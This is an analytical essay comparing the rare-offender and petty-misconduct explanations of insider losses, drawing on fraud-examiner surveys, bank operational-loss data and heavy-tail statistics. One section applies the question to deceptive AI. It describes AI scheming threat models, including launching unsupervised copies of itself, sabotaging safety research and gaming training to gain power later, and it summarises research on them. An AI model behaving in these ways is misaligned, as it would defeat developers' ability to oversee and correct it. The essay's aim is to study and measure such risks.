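# Rare serious offenders or common petty misconduct: what fraud and insider-threat data show, and how far it applies to deceptive AI

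## The question and how losses are measured

An insider is a person or system that an organisation trusts with authorised access to its assets, such as a bookkeeper who can issue payments, a nurse with a key to the drug cupboard or a contractor with a password to the customer database. Insider risk is the risk of harm from insiders, including theft of money or stock, leaked secrets, sabotaged equipment and padded expenses. Occupational fraud is using one's job for personal gain by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. Fraud examiners, bank supervisors, criminologists and security agencies gather data on insiders, mostly for their own purposes and under their own definitions.

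On the rare-offender hypothesis, most of the harm from employee misconduct comes from a few deliberate offenders in positions that let them do great damage, such as a finance director who drains an account over several years or a trader who hides a losing position. On the petty-misconduct hypothesis, most of it comes from ordinary employees who pocket stock, inflate claims and bend rules. Each act does little harm, but together they outweigh the occasional catastrophe. If rare offenders do most of the damage, an employer should spend its security budget on second signatures for large payments and close attention to a few dozen people. If petty misconduct does, the employer should spend it on stock counts, checking receipts and promoting honesty across the workplace.

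Petty misconduct here means deliberate rule-breaking. Negligence, which is harm done by carelessness or mistake, is a separate source of loss and belongs to neither hypothesis, but many datasets include it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, which covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". A count of incidents based on that definition would include misdirected emails as well as spying.

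### Four properties that come apart

The phrase "rare, serious offender" mixes four separate properties. Rarity is how often the offence happens. Intent is whether the insider meant to break a rule or do damage. Sophistication is the planning, concealment and technical skill in the offence. Placement is how much harm the insider's authority and access allow, regardless of skill.

A payments clerk who can approve transfers of up to $500,000 on her own may know nothing about computers beyond the payment screen. She can still send one transfer to her brother's account and do more damage in a minute than a gifted programmer in the mail room could do in a year. She has high placement and almost no sophistication. An administrator who wipes a customer database by typing a command into the wrong window has placement without intent. A shop assistant with an ingenious way of faking $15 refunds has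 intent and some sophistication, but very little placement.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, draw similar distinctions from known cases of human insiders, who differ in intent, covertness and access, among other things. They add that these characteristics are partly linked, since covertness implies some deception and deception implies some intent. Over time, insiders also typically acquire more access than their role gives them, so the access an offender has on the day of the crime may partly reflect earlier skill.

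Evidence about one property is therefore weak evidence about the others. If senior staff cause the largest losses, that supports a claim about placement but does not show whether the offenders were clever. Intent cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, because an embezzler and an employee who pads a taxi receipt both act on purpose.

### Frequency, severity and the average case

The expected annual loss from a class of offence is its frequency times its mean severity:

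expected loss = (incidents per year) × (mean cost of an incident)

An organisation's total loss is the sum of the losses from each class of misconduct. The loss from a class is the number of incidents multiplied by the average loss per incident. Both hypotheses are claims about this product, so incident counts cannot fully test either one without data on average losses.

The formula requires the mean loss, which can be far from the typical loss. The median is the loss that half of all cases exceed. A few very large losses raise the mean but have little effect on the median. For a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the mean exceeds the median by a factor of exp(σ²/2). That factor is about 1.6 when σ is 1, about 7 when σ is 2 and 90 when σ is 3. An analyst who multiplies the number of cases by the median loss, an easy mistake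 when a survey reports only medians, can understate the total by the same factor.

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few very large ones make up much of the total. Loss concentration measures this as the share of all loss due to the costliest cases or offenders. Two standard distributions give simple formulas for the share due to the costliest fraction p of cases.

For the lognormal, the share is

Φ(σ − z)

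where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and z is its (1 − p) quantile, about 2.33 for the costliest 1%. The formula follows from the Lorenz curve, which gives the share of the total belonging to the smallest cases. An appendix to *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives the lognormal Lorenz curve as Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − σ) for the smallest fraction q. Put q = 1 − p, subtract the result from one, and Φ(σ − z) remains. The typical size of a loss drops out, so the answer is the same in dollars or yen and for a corner shop or a bank, provided that σ is the same.

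For the Pareto distribution, the probability that a loss exceeds x is (x_min/x)^α, where x_min is the smallest loss in the distribution and α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. The fraction of cases above x is p = (x/x_min)^(−α), and when α is above 1 those cases hold a share (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)) of the total. Eliminating x gives the share of the costliest fraction p:

p^((α−1)/α)

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same result for personal wealth, with an exponent one higher than the α used here. The 80/20 rule is the special case where α = ln 5/ln 4, or about 1.16 (*Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics*, 2013).

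| Distribution of losses | Share of costliest 1% | Share of costliest 10% | Share of costliest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 39% | 56% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 76% | 88% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 5% | 22% | 34% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 58% |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 53% | 73% | 80% |

The largest 10% of cases account for similar shares of total losses under a lognormal with σ = 2 (76%) and a Pareto with α = 1.16 (73%), but the shares for the top 1% differ widely (37% against 53%). The choice between the two distributions therefore matters most for the largest cases, where there are fewest observations to decide it. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that researchers can rarely, if ever, be certain that a quantity follows a power law, the family to which the Pareto belongs, because the tail fluctuates too much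 from sample to sample and it is hard to tell where the power law begins. A common way to estimate α, the Hill method, uses only the largest observations. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives a rough guide of 1% to 5% of the sample, or 10 to 50 cases in a file of 1,000 frauds.

A heavy tail means that a few cases account for most of the loss. Those cases could be accidents, so a heavy tail alone does not establish the rare-offender hypothesis.

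### When the tail index is 1 or less

The Pareto formula fails when α is 1 or less, because the mean loss is then infinite and multiplying frequency by mean severity gives no finite expected loss. As cases accumulate, the share of total losses from the costliest 1%, or any other top fraction, approaches 100%. A few individual cases can also keep a substantial share of the total however many others there are, as *Power-laws in economy and finance* explains for wealth. When α is above 1, the largest case's share shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows.

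Chen and Wang defend the use of infinite-mean models for losses because such models often fit the data better and because a finite sample average need not settle down as the sample grows. They accept that no firm can lose an infinite amount of money and that the average of any real dataset is finite. The issue is relevant to insider losses because a tail index of 1 or less implies an infinite mean. They list an index of 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in firms, 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, and bank estimates both above and below 1.

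Putting a ceiling on losses makes the mean finite, but its value then depends mostly on the ceiling. If losses start at $1,000, follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.65 and cannot exceed $1m, the mean is about $19,000. Raising the ceiling to $1bn increases the mean to about $232,000, while the median stays near $2,900. The ceiling is the largest loss one insider could cause, which depends on where that insider is placed.

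### What a short record leaves out

A record of losses can be misleading even when the mean loss is finite. For example, a retailer might suffer 1,000 staff thefts a year at $200 each, and one $2m embezzlement every five years on average. The thefts cost $200,000 a year, and the embezzlement costs an average of $400,000 a year ($2m ÷ 5). Embezzlement therefore accounts for two-thirds of the expected annual loss of $600,000, but only about one in 5,000 incidents.

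Yet in four years out of five, all the observed losses come from small thefts. An auditor who examines one of those years will correctly conclude that small thefts caused 100% of that year's losses. In the fifth year they cause 9%, and neither figure is their share over the full five years.

A longer record helps, but slowly. If each year carries an independent one-in-five chance of an embezzlement, a three-year record has a 51% chance (0.8³) of containing none. The chance falls to 33% for five years and 11% for ten. The retailer would need fourteen years of books to bring it below 5%, and by then its tills, staff and controls would all have changed. Most short records therefore understate the rare offence, and a few overstate it badly.

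The example also makes the auditor's task easier by assuming that every embezzlement costs the same. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the largest loss among n cases grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). At α = 1.16, ten times as many cases means a largest loss about seven times as big, so the largest loss on record is a poor guide to how large future losses could be.

Pooling data from many firms is the obvious remedy. A hundred such retailers would suffer about 20 embezzlements a year, give or take four, and in most years embezzlement would account for between 62% and 71% of their combined losses. This works only if the firms face similar risks and if they notice and report the offences. The choice of average can also undo the benefit of pooling. A winsorised mean replaces extreme values with a set percentile before averaging, which makes it much steadier from year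 to year. If it is applied at the 99th percentile to the retailers' cases, the average offence costs $200, because every embezzlement is counted as a petty theft.

The thieves and the embezzler also need not be different people. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2022), in *Fraud Power Laws*, found a heavy tail in the size of detected misstatements in company accounts. They explain it with a model of a manager who manipulates earnings without knowing how good the monitor is. Each time the monitor misses a manipulation, the manager thinks less of the monitor and attempts a larger one, so the frauds grow steeply until someone catches him. In this model, small and large frauds are early and late stages of one career, so the measured concentration of losses depends on whether the analyst counts offences or offenders.

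In the model, more intensive detection can increase fraud, because the manager finds out sooner that the monitor is ineffective. The paper's empirical tests support the idea that managers learn this way, but the tests cover executives who manipulate earnings. They give little reason to assume that a shop assistant who takes $200 will go on to take $2m.

### Why researchers on AI deception ask the same question

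Companies and governments now give AI models access to code, documents and networks that they once reserved for staff. Martin and Mercer observe that their definition of an insider still works if "person" is replaced with "entity", although how far the analogy holds is disputed. Developers who want to guard against deception by these systems have to decide whether to look for a rare, well-chosen act by a model with a great deal of access or a steady run of small lies and shortcuts. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* makes a related distinction between concentrated and diffuse risks. An AI that only rarely recognises an opportunity to attack can still pose a concentrated risk, for example by launching an unsupervised copy of itself inside the company. Diffuse risks, such as the sabotage of safety research, require more frequent attacks. Developers also have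 only a short record to go on.

An AI system schemes when it deliberately and secretly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, breaks scheming into covert planning, pursuit of a misaligned goal and deceptive rationalisation. Other writers use the word more narrowly. A Redwood Research post separates training-time schemers, which game their training to gain power later, from behavioural schemers, which at some point take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers. Its author tentatively guesses that about 60% of training-time schemers would never become behavioural ones.

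Coherent scheming serves one goal across situations, while incoherent scheming consists of scattered episodes of deception with no lasting goal. The coherent schemer corresponds only loosely to the embezzler, and the incoherent one to the petty thief, because a coherent schemer might advance its goal through thousands of tiny acts, and an incoherent one with enough access might do something ruinous once.

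The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They ran models from 2025 on the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. The researchers call variance's share of total error "error-incoherence". It rose with the length of the model's reasoning or actions in every task and frontier model they measured. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on hard ones, though the second effect was less clear. The researchers infer that future failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit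 of a misaligned goal is less likely.

This is evidence about errors in general, and most errors involve no deception. High variance is closer to negligence than to petty misconduct. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, that a rock would count as highly coherent, and that the analysis basically assumes away deceptive schemers. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" lumps together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. A more basic problem for measuring losses is that the decomposition weighs each error by its distance from the right answer on a test, which doesn't indicate how much damage the same error would do in a system with real access.

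## Surveys of fraud investigators

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, first surveyed its members about their cases in the 1990s and now does so every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the 14th edition, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with combined losses of more than $3.4bn.

The survey ran online from July to September 2025 and drew 10,276 responses, of which ACFE could use 2,402. Each respondent described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the respondent had to be reasonably sure who the offenders were. Most respondents (59%) investigate fraud for their own employer. Another 22% work for firms that investigate fraud for clients, and 17% work in law enforcement. The survey covers only occupational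 fraud, so it excludes negligence and sabotage.

### The largest-case rule

An investigator who handled forty padded expense accounts and one fraud by a finance director during the period reports only the finance director's fraud, so the data omit the other forty cases. Such omissions are common. Some 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 cases in the previous two years, while 41% had investigated five or fewer. Even if every respondent had investigated only the minimum number of cases in their band, the average would be about nine, or 22,000 cases in all. The survey therefore covers at most about one in nine of the frauds its respondents investigated.

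The rule affects the busiest investigators most. If everyone draws cases at random from the same pool, the largest of five cases will typically fall in the costliest 13% of the pool, and the largest of twenty in the costliest 3% or 4%.

As a result, researchers cannot use the survey to compare petty and large frauds directly. It is a sample of large frauds, plus some small ones from people who had nothing bigger to report. The first edition, ACFE's *Report to the Nation* (1996), warned that it was not a random survey and generally included only the more serious cases. In its smallest case, a bank teller took $22 from her cash drawer.

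The missing cases could still add up to a large sum. About 20,000 of them would have to average $170,000 to match the $3.4bn in the survey, which seems high given that investigators passed them over as smaller cases. But a respondent who answered "more than 20" could have investigated 200 cases. If the busiest respondents averaged 100 cases each, the missing frauds would need to average only about $45,000. Neither calculation includes thefts that a shop manager deals with without calling a fraud examiner.

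ACFE also counts a whole scheme as one case, however many separate thefts it contains. Expense-reimbursement frauds ran for a median of 18 months and cost about $1,900 a month, so one case could easily consist of dozens of petty inflated claims. ACFE's statistical table lists 169 expense frauds with a mean loss of $113,000. Together they come to $19m, well under 1% of the survey's total losses, but the largest-case rule had already excluded most smaller expense frauds.

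### How concentrated the losses are

The median case cost $104,000. A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, a quarter cost $600,000 or more, and one in five cost at least $1m. The mean is $1,457,000, 14 times the median.

That mean is winsorised, and the true mean is higher. ACFE capped losses in the costliest 2.5% of cases, about 60 of them, at the 97.5th percentile. It did this partly so that nobody could identify the victims of very large frauds, but these cases matter most to the rare-offender hypothesis.

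A lognormal curve gives an estimate of loss concentration from the published quartiles. On a logarithmic scale, the quartiles of a lognormal lie 0.6745 standard deviations either side of the median, so

σ = ln(600,000 / 22,000) / (2 × 0.6745) ≈ 2.45

With a median of $104,000, this curve puts about 18% of cases at $1m or more. The survey's figure is 20%, so the fit is decent in that range. The concentration formula for the lognormal, Φ(σ − z), then gives these shares:

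| Cases | Estimated share of all loss |
|---|---|
| Costliest 1% | 55% |
| Costliest 10% | 88% |
| Costliest 20% | 95% |
| Cheaper half | under 1% |

These percentages are calculated from ACFE's published figures; ACFE did not report them itself. They also assume that losses follow the lognormal far above $1m, which is probably not quite true. If they did, a mean winsorised in ACFE's way would be about $970,000, but the actual figure is about 50% higher. The actual tail is heavier than the lognormal's, so the true concentration is probably higher than these percentages.

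A cruder calculation uses only the quartiles and the mean, without a curve. The cheapest quarter of cases cost at most $22,000 each, the next quarter at most $104,000 and the third at most $600,000. Together, these three quarters contribute at most $181,500 to the mean of $1,457,000. The costliest quarter therefore accounts for at least 87% of the total loss, and the cheapest half for at most about 2%.

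The 1996 edition reported its largest case, which gives an idea of what winsorising can hide. The owner of a savings and loan association diverted millions of dollars to cover his own bad investments, and the eventual cost to taxpayers was $2.5bn, a sixth of the $15bn total for 2,608 cases. That cost was far larger than the "millions" he diverted, so a very large loss can follow from a much smaller theft.

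### Who causes the loss

ACFE reports the number of cases and the mean loss for various groups of offenders. Multiplying the two gives each group's total loss. For example, 333 cases involving owners and executives, at a mean of $4,198,000, come to about $1.4bn. The last column of the table comes from this calculation. Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Offender or scheme | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of loss |
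|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 42% | $52,000 | $890,000 | 24% |
| Manager | 42% | $125,000 | $1,183,000 | 32% |
| Owner or executive | 17% | $475,000 | $4,198,000 | 44% |
| One perpetrator | 51% | $55,000 | $696,000 | 24% |
| Two perpetrators | 18% | $125,000 | $1,490,000 | 18% |
| Three or more perpetrators | 31% | $324,000 | $2,798,000 | 58% |
| Under 1 year with employer | 10% | $50,000 | $674,000 | 5% |
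| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 | $1,042,000 | 32% |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 | $1,870,000 | 29% |
| Over 10 years | 21% | $200,000 | $2,380,000 | 34% |

Owners and executives committed a sixth of the frauds but caused 44% of the loss, which is good evidence that a fraudster's position affects the size of the loss. In 1996, ACFE attributed a similar pattern mainly to the financial control that goes with each position. The largest-case rule exaggerates the pattern, because an investigator who handles one executive's fraud and one clerk's theft will usually report the executive's. Winsorising the losses probably has the opposite effect, because executives likely committed more than their share of the very largest frauds.

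Rank still explains only part of the concentration. The mean loss from an employee's fraud is 17 times the median, so a few employees must cause very large losses. By the same reasoning as before, the costliest quarter of employee frauds must average at least $3.2m each, which is about where the costliest quarter of executive frauds begins. Fitting a lognormal to each rank separately gives a σ of 2.5 for employees, 2.2 for managers and 2.6 for executives, so losses vary about as much within a rank as across the whole survey. On this estimate, differences between ranks account for only about a tenth of the variance in the logarithm of loss.

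Some of the remaining variation probably comes from differences in access that job titles do not capture, such as a payments clerk's ability to approve large transfers alone. Staff in finance departments committed 6% of the frauds and caused about 12% of the loss. Staff in information technology, who presumably have more technical skill than most, committed 4% and caused about 2%.

The survey contains little evidence that large losses require sophistication. Offenders tried to conceal the fraud in 89% of cases, but the most common methods were creating fake paper documents (39%) and altering real ones (33%). Respondents most often blamed a lack of internal controls (33%), followed by someone overriding existing controls (19%). However, these figures cover all cases, and the few largest frauds may have been more sophisticated.

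### When the loss is a false number

Asset misappropriation, the theft or misuse of an employer's resources, occurred in 90% of cases and had a median loss of $100,000. Corruption occurred in 45% and had a median loss of $150,000. Financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately misstates the accounts, occurred in only 6% but had a median loss of $1 million. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one case can involve several kinds of fraud.

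The $1m measures the gross size of the misstatement rather than a loss in the ordinary sense. ACFE asks for this figure because false accounts harm many different people, such as investors and lenders, and it regards the total harm as extremely difficult to estimate. A company that reports $10m of imaginary sales is recorded as losing $10m, although nobody has taken $10m from it.

A substantial part of the measured loss is the size of false entries in company accounts. ACFE's statistical table lists 101 financial statement frauds with a mean loss of $13.9m, which comes to $1.4bn, or about 40% of the survey's $3.4bn total. The percentage is rough because ACFE may have winsorised each category separately, in which case the category totals need not add up to the overall total.

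Excluding financial statement fraud would substantially lower the executives' 44% share of the loss only if executives were responsible for much more than 44% of the misstated dollars. They may well be, since such fraud features in 20% of cases from executive and upper-management departments, against 2% to 9% in the seven other departments with the most cases. But executives account for about 40 of roughly 105 such frauds, and the other 65 came from accounting, sales and elsewhere. Unless the executives' misstatements were considerably larger than everyone else's, excluding all these frauds would leave the executives' share of the loss about the same.

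The high median for executives is safer. Most of their cases involve no misstatement, so a few enormous false entries would hardly move it.

### Conspiracies

Frauds with three or more perpetrators make up 31% of cases and 58% of losses. ACFE suggests that groups find it easier to get around controls, which makes sense where one person must prepare a payment and another must approve it. The size of a fraud could also affect how many perpetrators are found. A large fraud may need more people, and a large loss justifies a longer investigation, which may identify more of those involved.

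The concentration nearly disappears when losses are counted per person instead of per case. The mean loss per person was $696,000 for lone offenders, $745,000 for pairs, and at most $933,000 for groups of three or more. The 2,054 cases with the necessary data involved at least 3,689 offenders, and at least 1,893 of them (51%) belonged to groups of three or more. These larger groups therefore caused 58% of the loss and made up at least 51% of the offenders. If they had four members on average, they would make up 58% of the offenders too.

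Some of these people were outsiders. Respondents named vendors among the other participants in 29% of cases and customers in 11%. Median losses were higher when the co-conspirators were vendors ($240,000) or customers ($372,000) than when they were other employees ($200,000). In a kickback scheme, for example, a well-placed insider such as a purchasing manager may collude with a supplier's salesman, who is an outsider. Controls aimed at one exceptional individual would miss much of this collusion, and so would a campaign to make the whole workforce more honest.

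### Time in the job and time undetected

The median loss rises with the offender's tenure, from $50,000 in the first year of employment to $200,000 after ten years, though less steeply than it rises with rank. Offenders with more than ten years' service committed 21% of the frauds and caused 34% of the total loss.

It is hard to tell what tenure itself contributes because ACFE's tables do not separate the possible explanations. Long-serving staff tend to be more senior and have had longer to steal. Martin and Mercer also observed that insiders gain more access over the years than their jobs require.

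Executives' schemes lasted a median of 23 months and employees' schemes a median of 8. Velocity, which ACFE calculates by dividing median loss by median duration, was $20,700 a month for executives and $6,300 for employees. The median executive fraud runs 2.9 times as long as the median employee fraud and takes money 3.3 times as fast, so it costs 9.5 times as much. In proportional terms, the longer time to detection accounts for nearly half the gap between the ranks.

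Across all ranks, a third of the frauds were detected within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000. Some of the small frauds would therefore probably have grown large if they had not been detected early. An employee whom a colleague reports in the third month looks like a petty offender, but might have caused one of the largest losses under an inattentive supervisor.

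Cheynel and colleagues' model of earnings manipulation predicts that frauds grow faster the longer they go undetected. ACFE's figures offer some support for this, but only among the longest schemes. Dividing the median loss by the midpoint of each duration band gives a fairly steady $8,000 to $10,500 a month for schemes that lasted between seven months and four years, and about $15,000 a month for those that ended in their fifth year. But each band covers different frauds by different people, and the longest ones may have been larger from the start.

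### Clean records

The survey gives employers little reason to think they could prevent most of the damage by screening out a few habitual offenders when hiring. In 88% of cases the offender had never faced a fraud charge, and only 4% had a previous conviction. As far as was known, 85% had never been disciplined for fraud by an employer. Employers had run background checks on 64% of the offenders, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying.

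ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), which had similar figures, concluded that most occupational fraudsters are first-time offenders. The data show only that most have no known record, largely because employers often don't report fraud to the police. Victim organisations referred 69% of cases to law enforcement in the 2008 edition and 54% in the 2026 edition. The most common reasons for not referring a case were that internal discipline seemed sufficient (51%) and that the organisation feared bad publicity (35%).

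In Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026), ACFE's research director, Mason Wilder, explains that an offender who loses a job but whose case never reaches the police can find another job where the controls have the same weakness, and the new employer's background check will show nothing. The 1996 edition describes a worse failure, in which a bookkeeper stole $186,000 from a four-person law office. The partner learned only later that she already had two embezzlement convictions and had served four years in prison. After leaving, she stole from two more employers.

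In the 2026 survey, organisations dismissed 52% of the owners and executives who committed fraud, compared with 75% of the employees, and imposed no punishment on 12%, compared with 2% of employees. Owners and executives are therefore the least likely to have earlier offences on record, even though they caused the largest losses.

More surprisingly, some employers had already disciplined the offender for fraud. Of the offenders with a disciplinary history for fraud, 53% had been disciplined by the victim organisation and another 12% by both the victim and a previous employer. Together, these two groups make up roughly one in ten of all offenders. Acting on what the organisation already knew might have prevented more of these frauds than better screening of job applicants.

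### Thirty years of the same ordering

ACFE marks the survey's anniversary by comparing the 1996 and 2026 editions, under a heading that has fraudsters moving up the organisation chart.

| Rank | Share of cases, 1996 | Share of cases, 2026 | Median loss, 1996 | Median loss, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 58% | 41% | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Manager | 30% | 41% | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 12% | 16% | $1,000,000 | $475,000 |

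The increase among managers is large, but the two surveys differ in who responded and which cases they covered. In 1996 ACFE required every certified examiner to submit a case, and the cases came mostly from the previous ten years. Now participation is voluntary and the case must be recent. The early editions also covered only the United States, whereas most of the 2026 cases come from elsewhere. Any of these differences could have changed the mix of ranks without any change in who commits fraud.

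The executives' share has not risen steadily either. It was 19% two years earlier, according to Security Management's *Beyond Bankman-Fried* (2024), and then fell to 16%.

The order of the medians has lasted, with executives causing larger losses than employees. The executives' median loss was about 17 times that of employees in 1996, nearly 11 times in 2016 and 9.5 times in 2026. The gap has narrowed because the executives' median has more than halved, and the real fall is steeper because ACFE does not adjust the 1996 figures for inflation. Still, the pattern has held through three decades of changes in sampling and geography, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one survey. All the editions share the bias towards serious cases, so comparing them cannot correct for it.

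### KPMG's investigators

The accounting firm KPMG also surveys its own investigators. Its *Global profiles of the fraudster* (2025) has charts covering 265 offenders, from cases that KPMG member firms investigated between 2020 and 2025. Executives made up 31% of the offenders, managers 30% and staff 24%. Companies are unlikely to pay KPMG to investigate petty theft, so the cases are large, and one in five cost more than $5m.

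KPMG does not give losses by rank, but it does give them by authority, which is closer to placement. Frauds exceeded $1m in 49% of cases where the investigators considered that the offender had "unlimited authority", compared with 12% where authority was limited. This big difference comes from a separate set of cases, but it needs some caution because the investigators judged authority after they knew the outcome. A large loss may well have made them more likely to describe the offender's authority as unlimited.

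Collusion was slightly more common in KPMG's survey than in ACFE's, at 55% of cases against 49%. About 65% of offenders in KPMG's survey had more than six years' service, while 44% of those in ACFE's had at least six. If collusion and long service go with larger losses, one would expect both differences, because KPMG's sample consists of larger frauds.

### The 5% estimate

ACFE's best-known number is an estimate by its survey respondents, not a figure calculated from its cases. ACFE asks them what percentage of revenue a typical organisation loses to fraud each year, and in 2026, as in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), the answer was 5%. Applying that rate to a gross world product of $110.98tn gives an annual loss of more than $5.5tn.

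ACFE acknowledged in 2016 that the figure was based solely on participants' opinions, not on any specific loss data. It defended the estimate by arguing that, since nobody can count undetected fraud, thousands of experienced investigators probably understand the harm as well as anyone. It also cited Jim Gee and Mark Button's review of fraud-cost calculations, which found an average of 5.6%.

Fraud examiners see organisations where someone has found a fraud and know much less about those where nothing happened, so their experience is not quite right for this question. In 1996 ACFE asked examiners about the average organisation and then about their own. The median answer was 6% both times, which ACFE found somewhat reassuring, but the same people gave both answers, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The estimate has also stayed at 5% while the median loss per case in the survey fell from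 $150,000 in 2016 to $104,000 in 2026. Respondents could have read the previous edition's figure many times before giving their own.

The global total would be wrong even if the percentage were right, because it applies a percentage of revenue to gross world product. Gross world product counts only the value that each firm adds, whereas revenue counts steel once when the steelmaker sells it and again when it is sold as part of a car. Total revenue is therefore much larger than world product, and 5% of it would be more than $5.5tn.

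ACFE's own cases provide a rough test of the 5% estimate. At that rate, a company with revenue of $1bn would lose $50m a year. Among organisations of that size or larger, the frauds in the survey had a median loss of $145,000 and a mean of $1,773,000. To lose $50m, the company would have to suffer about 28 frauds of mean size every year, or about 345 of median size, and these are the largest cases that the investigators had. A company with revenue of $10m would lose $500,000 a year at the 5% rate. A single fraud of about $1m, the mean for organisations with revenue under $50m, would equal two years of those losses. An unlucky firm could lose that much, but the estimate is supposed to describe a typical firm.

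So if large companies do lose 5% of revenue, most of the money must go in ways that hardly appear in the survey, whether through enormous undetected frauds or through petty theft on a vast scale. The estimate does not show which. A later section examines attempts to measure undetected fraud directly, without asking investigators to guess.

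## Bank loss databases and rogue traders

Each respondent to ACFE's survey describes only the largest fraud they investigated, but banks log every operational loss above a set threshold, whether it came from a dishonest cashier, a flooded branch or a payment sent twice. They use these records to help work out how much capital to hold against operational risk, the risk of loss from failures of processes, people or systems or from outside events. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, requires them to hold this capital. Each entry in the log gives the amount, the dates, the line of business and one of seven event types.

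Internal fraud is one of the seven categories. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), describes it as losses from acts in which at least one insider means to defraud someone, misappropriate property or get round regulations, the law or company policy. It includes unauthorised activity, such as rogue trading and false valuations; theft and forgery, including embezzlement and bribes; and deliberate damage to computer systems by staff. The category is wider than occupational fraud because the insider need not gain anything. For example, it includes losses caused by a trader who secretly exceeds his limits, even if he takes no money for himself.

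Bank loss databases come closest to a complete count of insider losses, because they include events that cost the bank money whether or not an investigator noticed them. They still miss losses that nobody at the bank notices or enters. The Federal Reserve's *Results of the 2004 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2005) covers 23 American institutions, only ten of which described their data as fully comprehensive.

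### Internal fraud among other losses

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, has collected these records several times. Its *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses from 119 banks, totalling €59.6bn. Most of the data ended in December 2007 or March 2008. Because the banks used different thresholds for recording losses, the committee based its main comparisons on losses of at least €20,000. It also kept only the period in which each bank's reporting looked steady, and converted the results to annual figures.

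| Event type | Share of events | Share of loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 4.2% | 6.1% | €437,000 |
| External fraud | 26.3% | 8.0% | €91,000 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 17.5% | 6.0% | €102,000 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 18.2% | 52.4% | €866,000 |
| Damage to physical assets | 1.2% | 1.4% | €350,000 |
| Business disruption and system failures | 2.0% | 1.2% | €184,000 |
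| Execution, delivery and process management | 30.6% | 24.9% | €244,000 |

Each mean is a category's annual loss divided by its annual number of events. The 119 banks had 1,374 cases of internal fraud a year, which cost them €600m. That is roughly 11 or 12 cases and €5m per bank. The average internal fraud cost nearly five times as much as the average external fraud. But failures in processing transactions, most of them presumably honest errors, cost four times as much in total as internal fraud.

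The average loss from an internal fraud depended heavily on where in the bank it happened. Retail banking had 71% of the cases and 33% of the total loss, with a mean loss of €203,000 per case. Trading and sales had 2% of the cases, about 32 a year, but 24% of the total loss, and its mean of €4.5m per case was 22 times that of retail banking. A trader can put far more of the bank's money at risk than a branch cashier can, so this is further evidence that a person's placement affects how much a fraud loses the bank. In one respect it is better evidence than ACFE's comparison of ranks, because no investigator chose which cases to report.

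### Where the very large losses come from

The 20 largest losses in the exercise came to €17.6bn, or 29.5% of the total for all 10.6 million. The committee's breakdown by size, which uses only the steady reporting periods, gives a fuller picture:

| Size of loss | Number of losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 to €100,000 | 121,533 | €5.2bn |
| €100,000 to €1m | 30,598 | €8.1bn |
| €1m to €10m | 3,208 | €8.8bn |
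| €10m to €100m | 333 | €8.2bn |
| €100m or more | 41 | €21.8bn |

Losses of €2m or more made up 1.2% of the events above €20,000 but 70% of the total amount lost. This is at least as concentrated as the ACFE cases, where the costliest 1% accounted for 55% of the loss under the fitted lognormal distribution.

Yet relatively little of this concentration comes from internal fraud. More than half of total losses came from "clients, products and business practices", the category for a bank's failures towards its customers. Half of that amount came from about 100 corporate-finance events a year, with a mean loss of €25.6m. The committee traces the worst year, 2002, to a few large losses linked to accounting fraud at corporate clients of North American banks. Rare, well-placed insiders at the clients, rather than at the banks, may well have been behind those losses.

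The same pattern is stronger in the American exercise. Business-practice losses were 79.8% of the annual total, and the five largest losses made up between 35% and 65% of the total value of reported losses. The Federal Reserve gave only a range to protect the banks' identities.

A few events can also change the ranking of loss categories. Damage to physical assets accounted for 29% of losses in the Basel Committee's previous exercise, which covered 2001 and included the September 11 attacks. In the 2008 exercise, its share was about 1%. Each category's share, including internal fraud's 6%, therefore depends partly on which disasters happened during the period.

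### Later records

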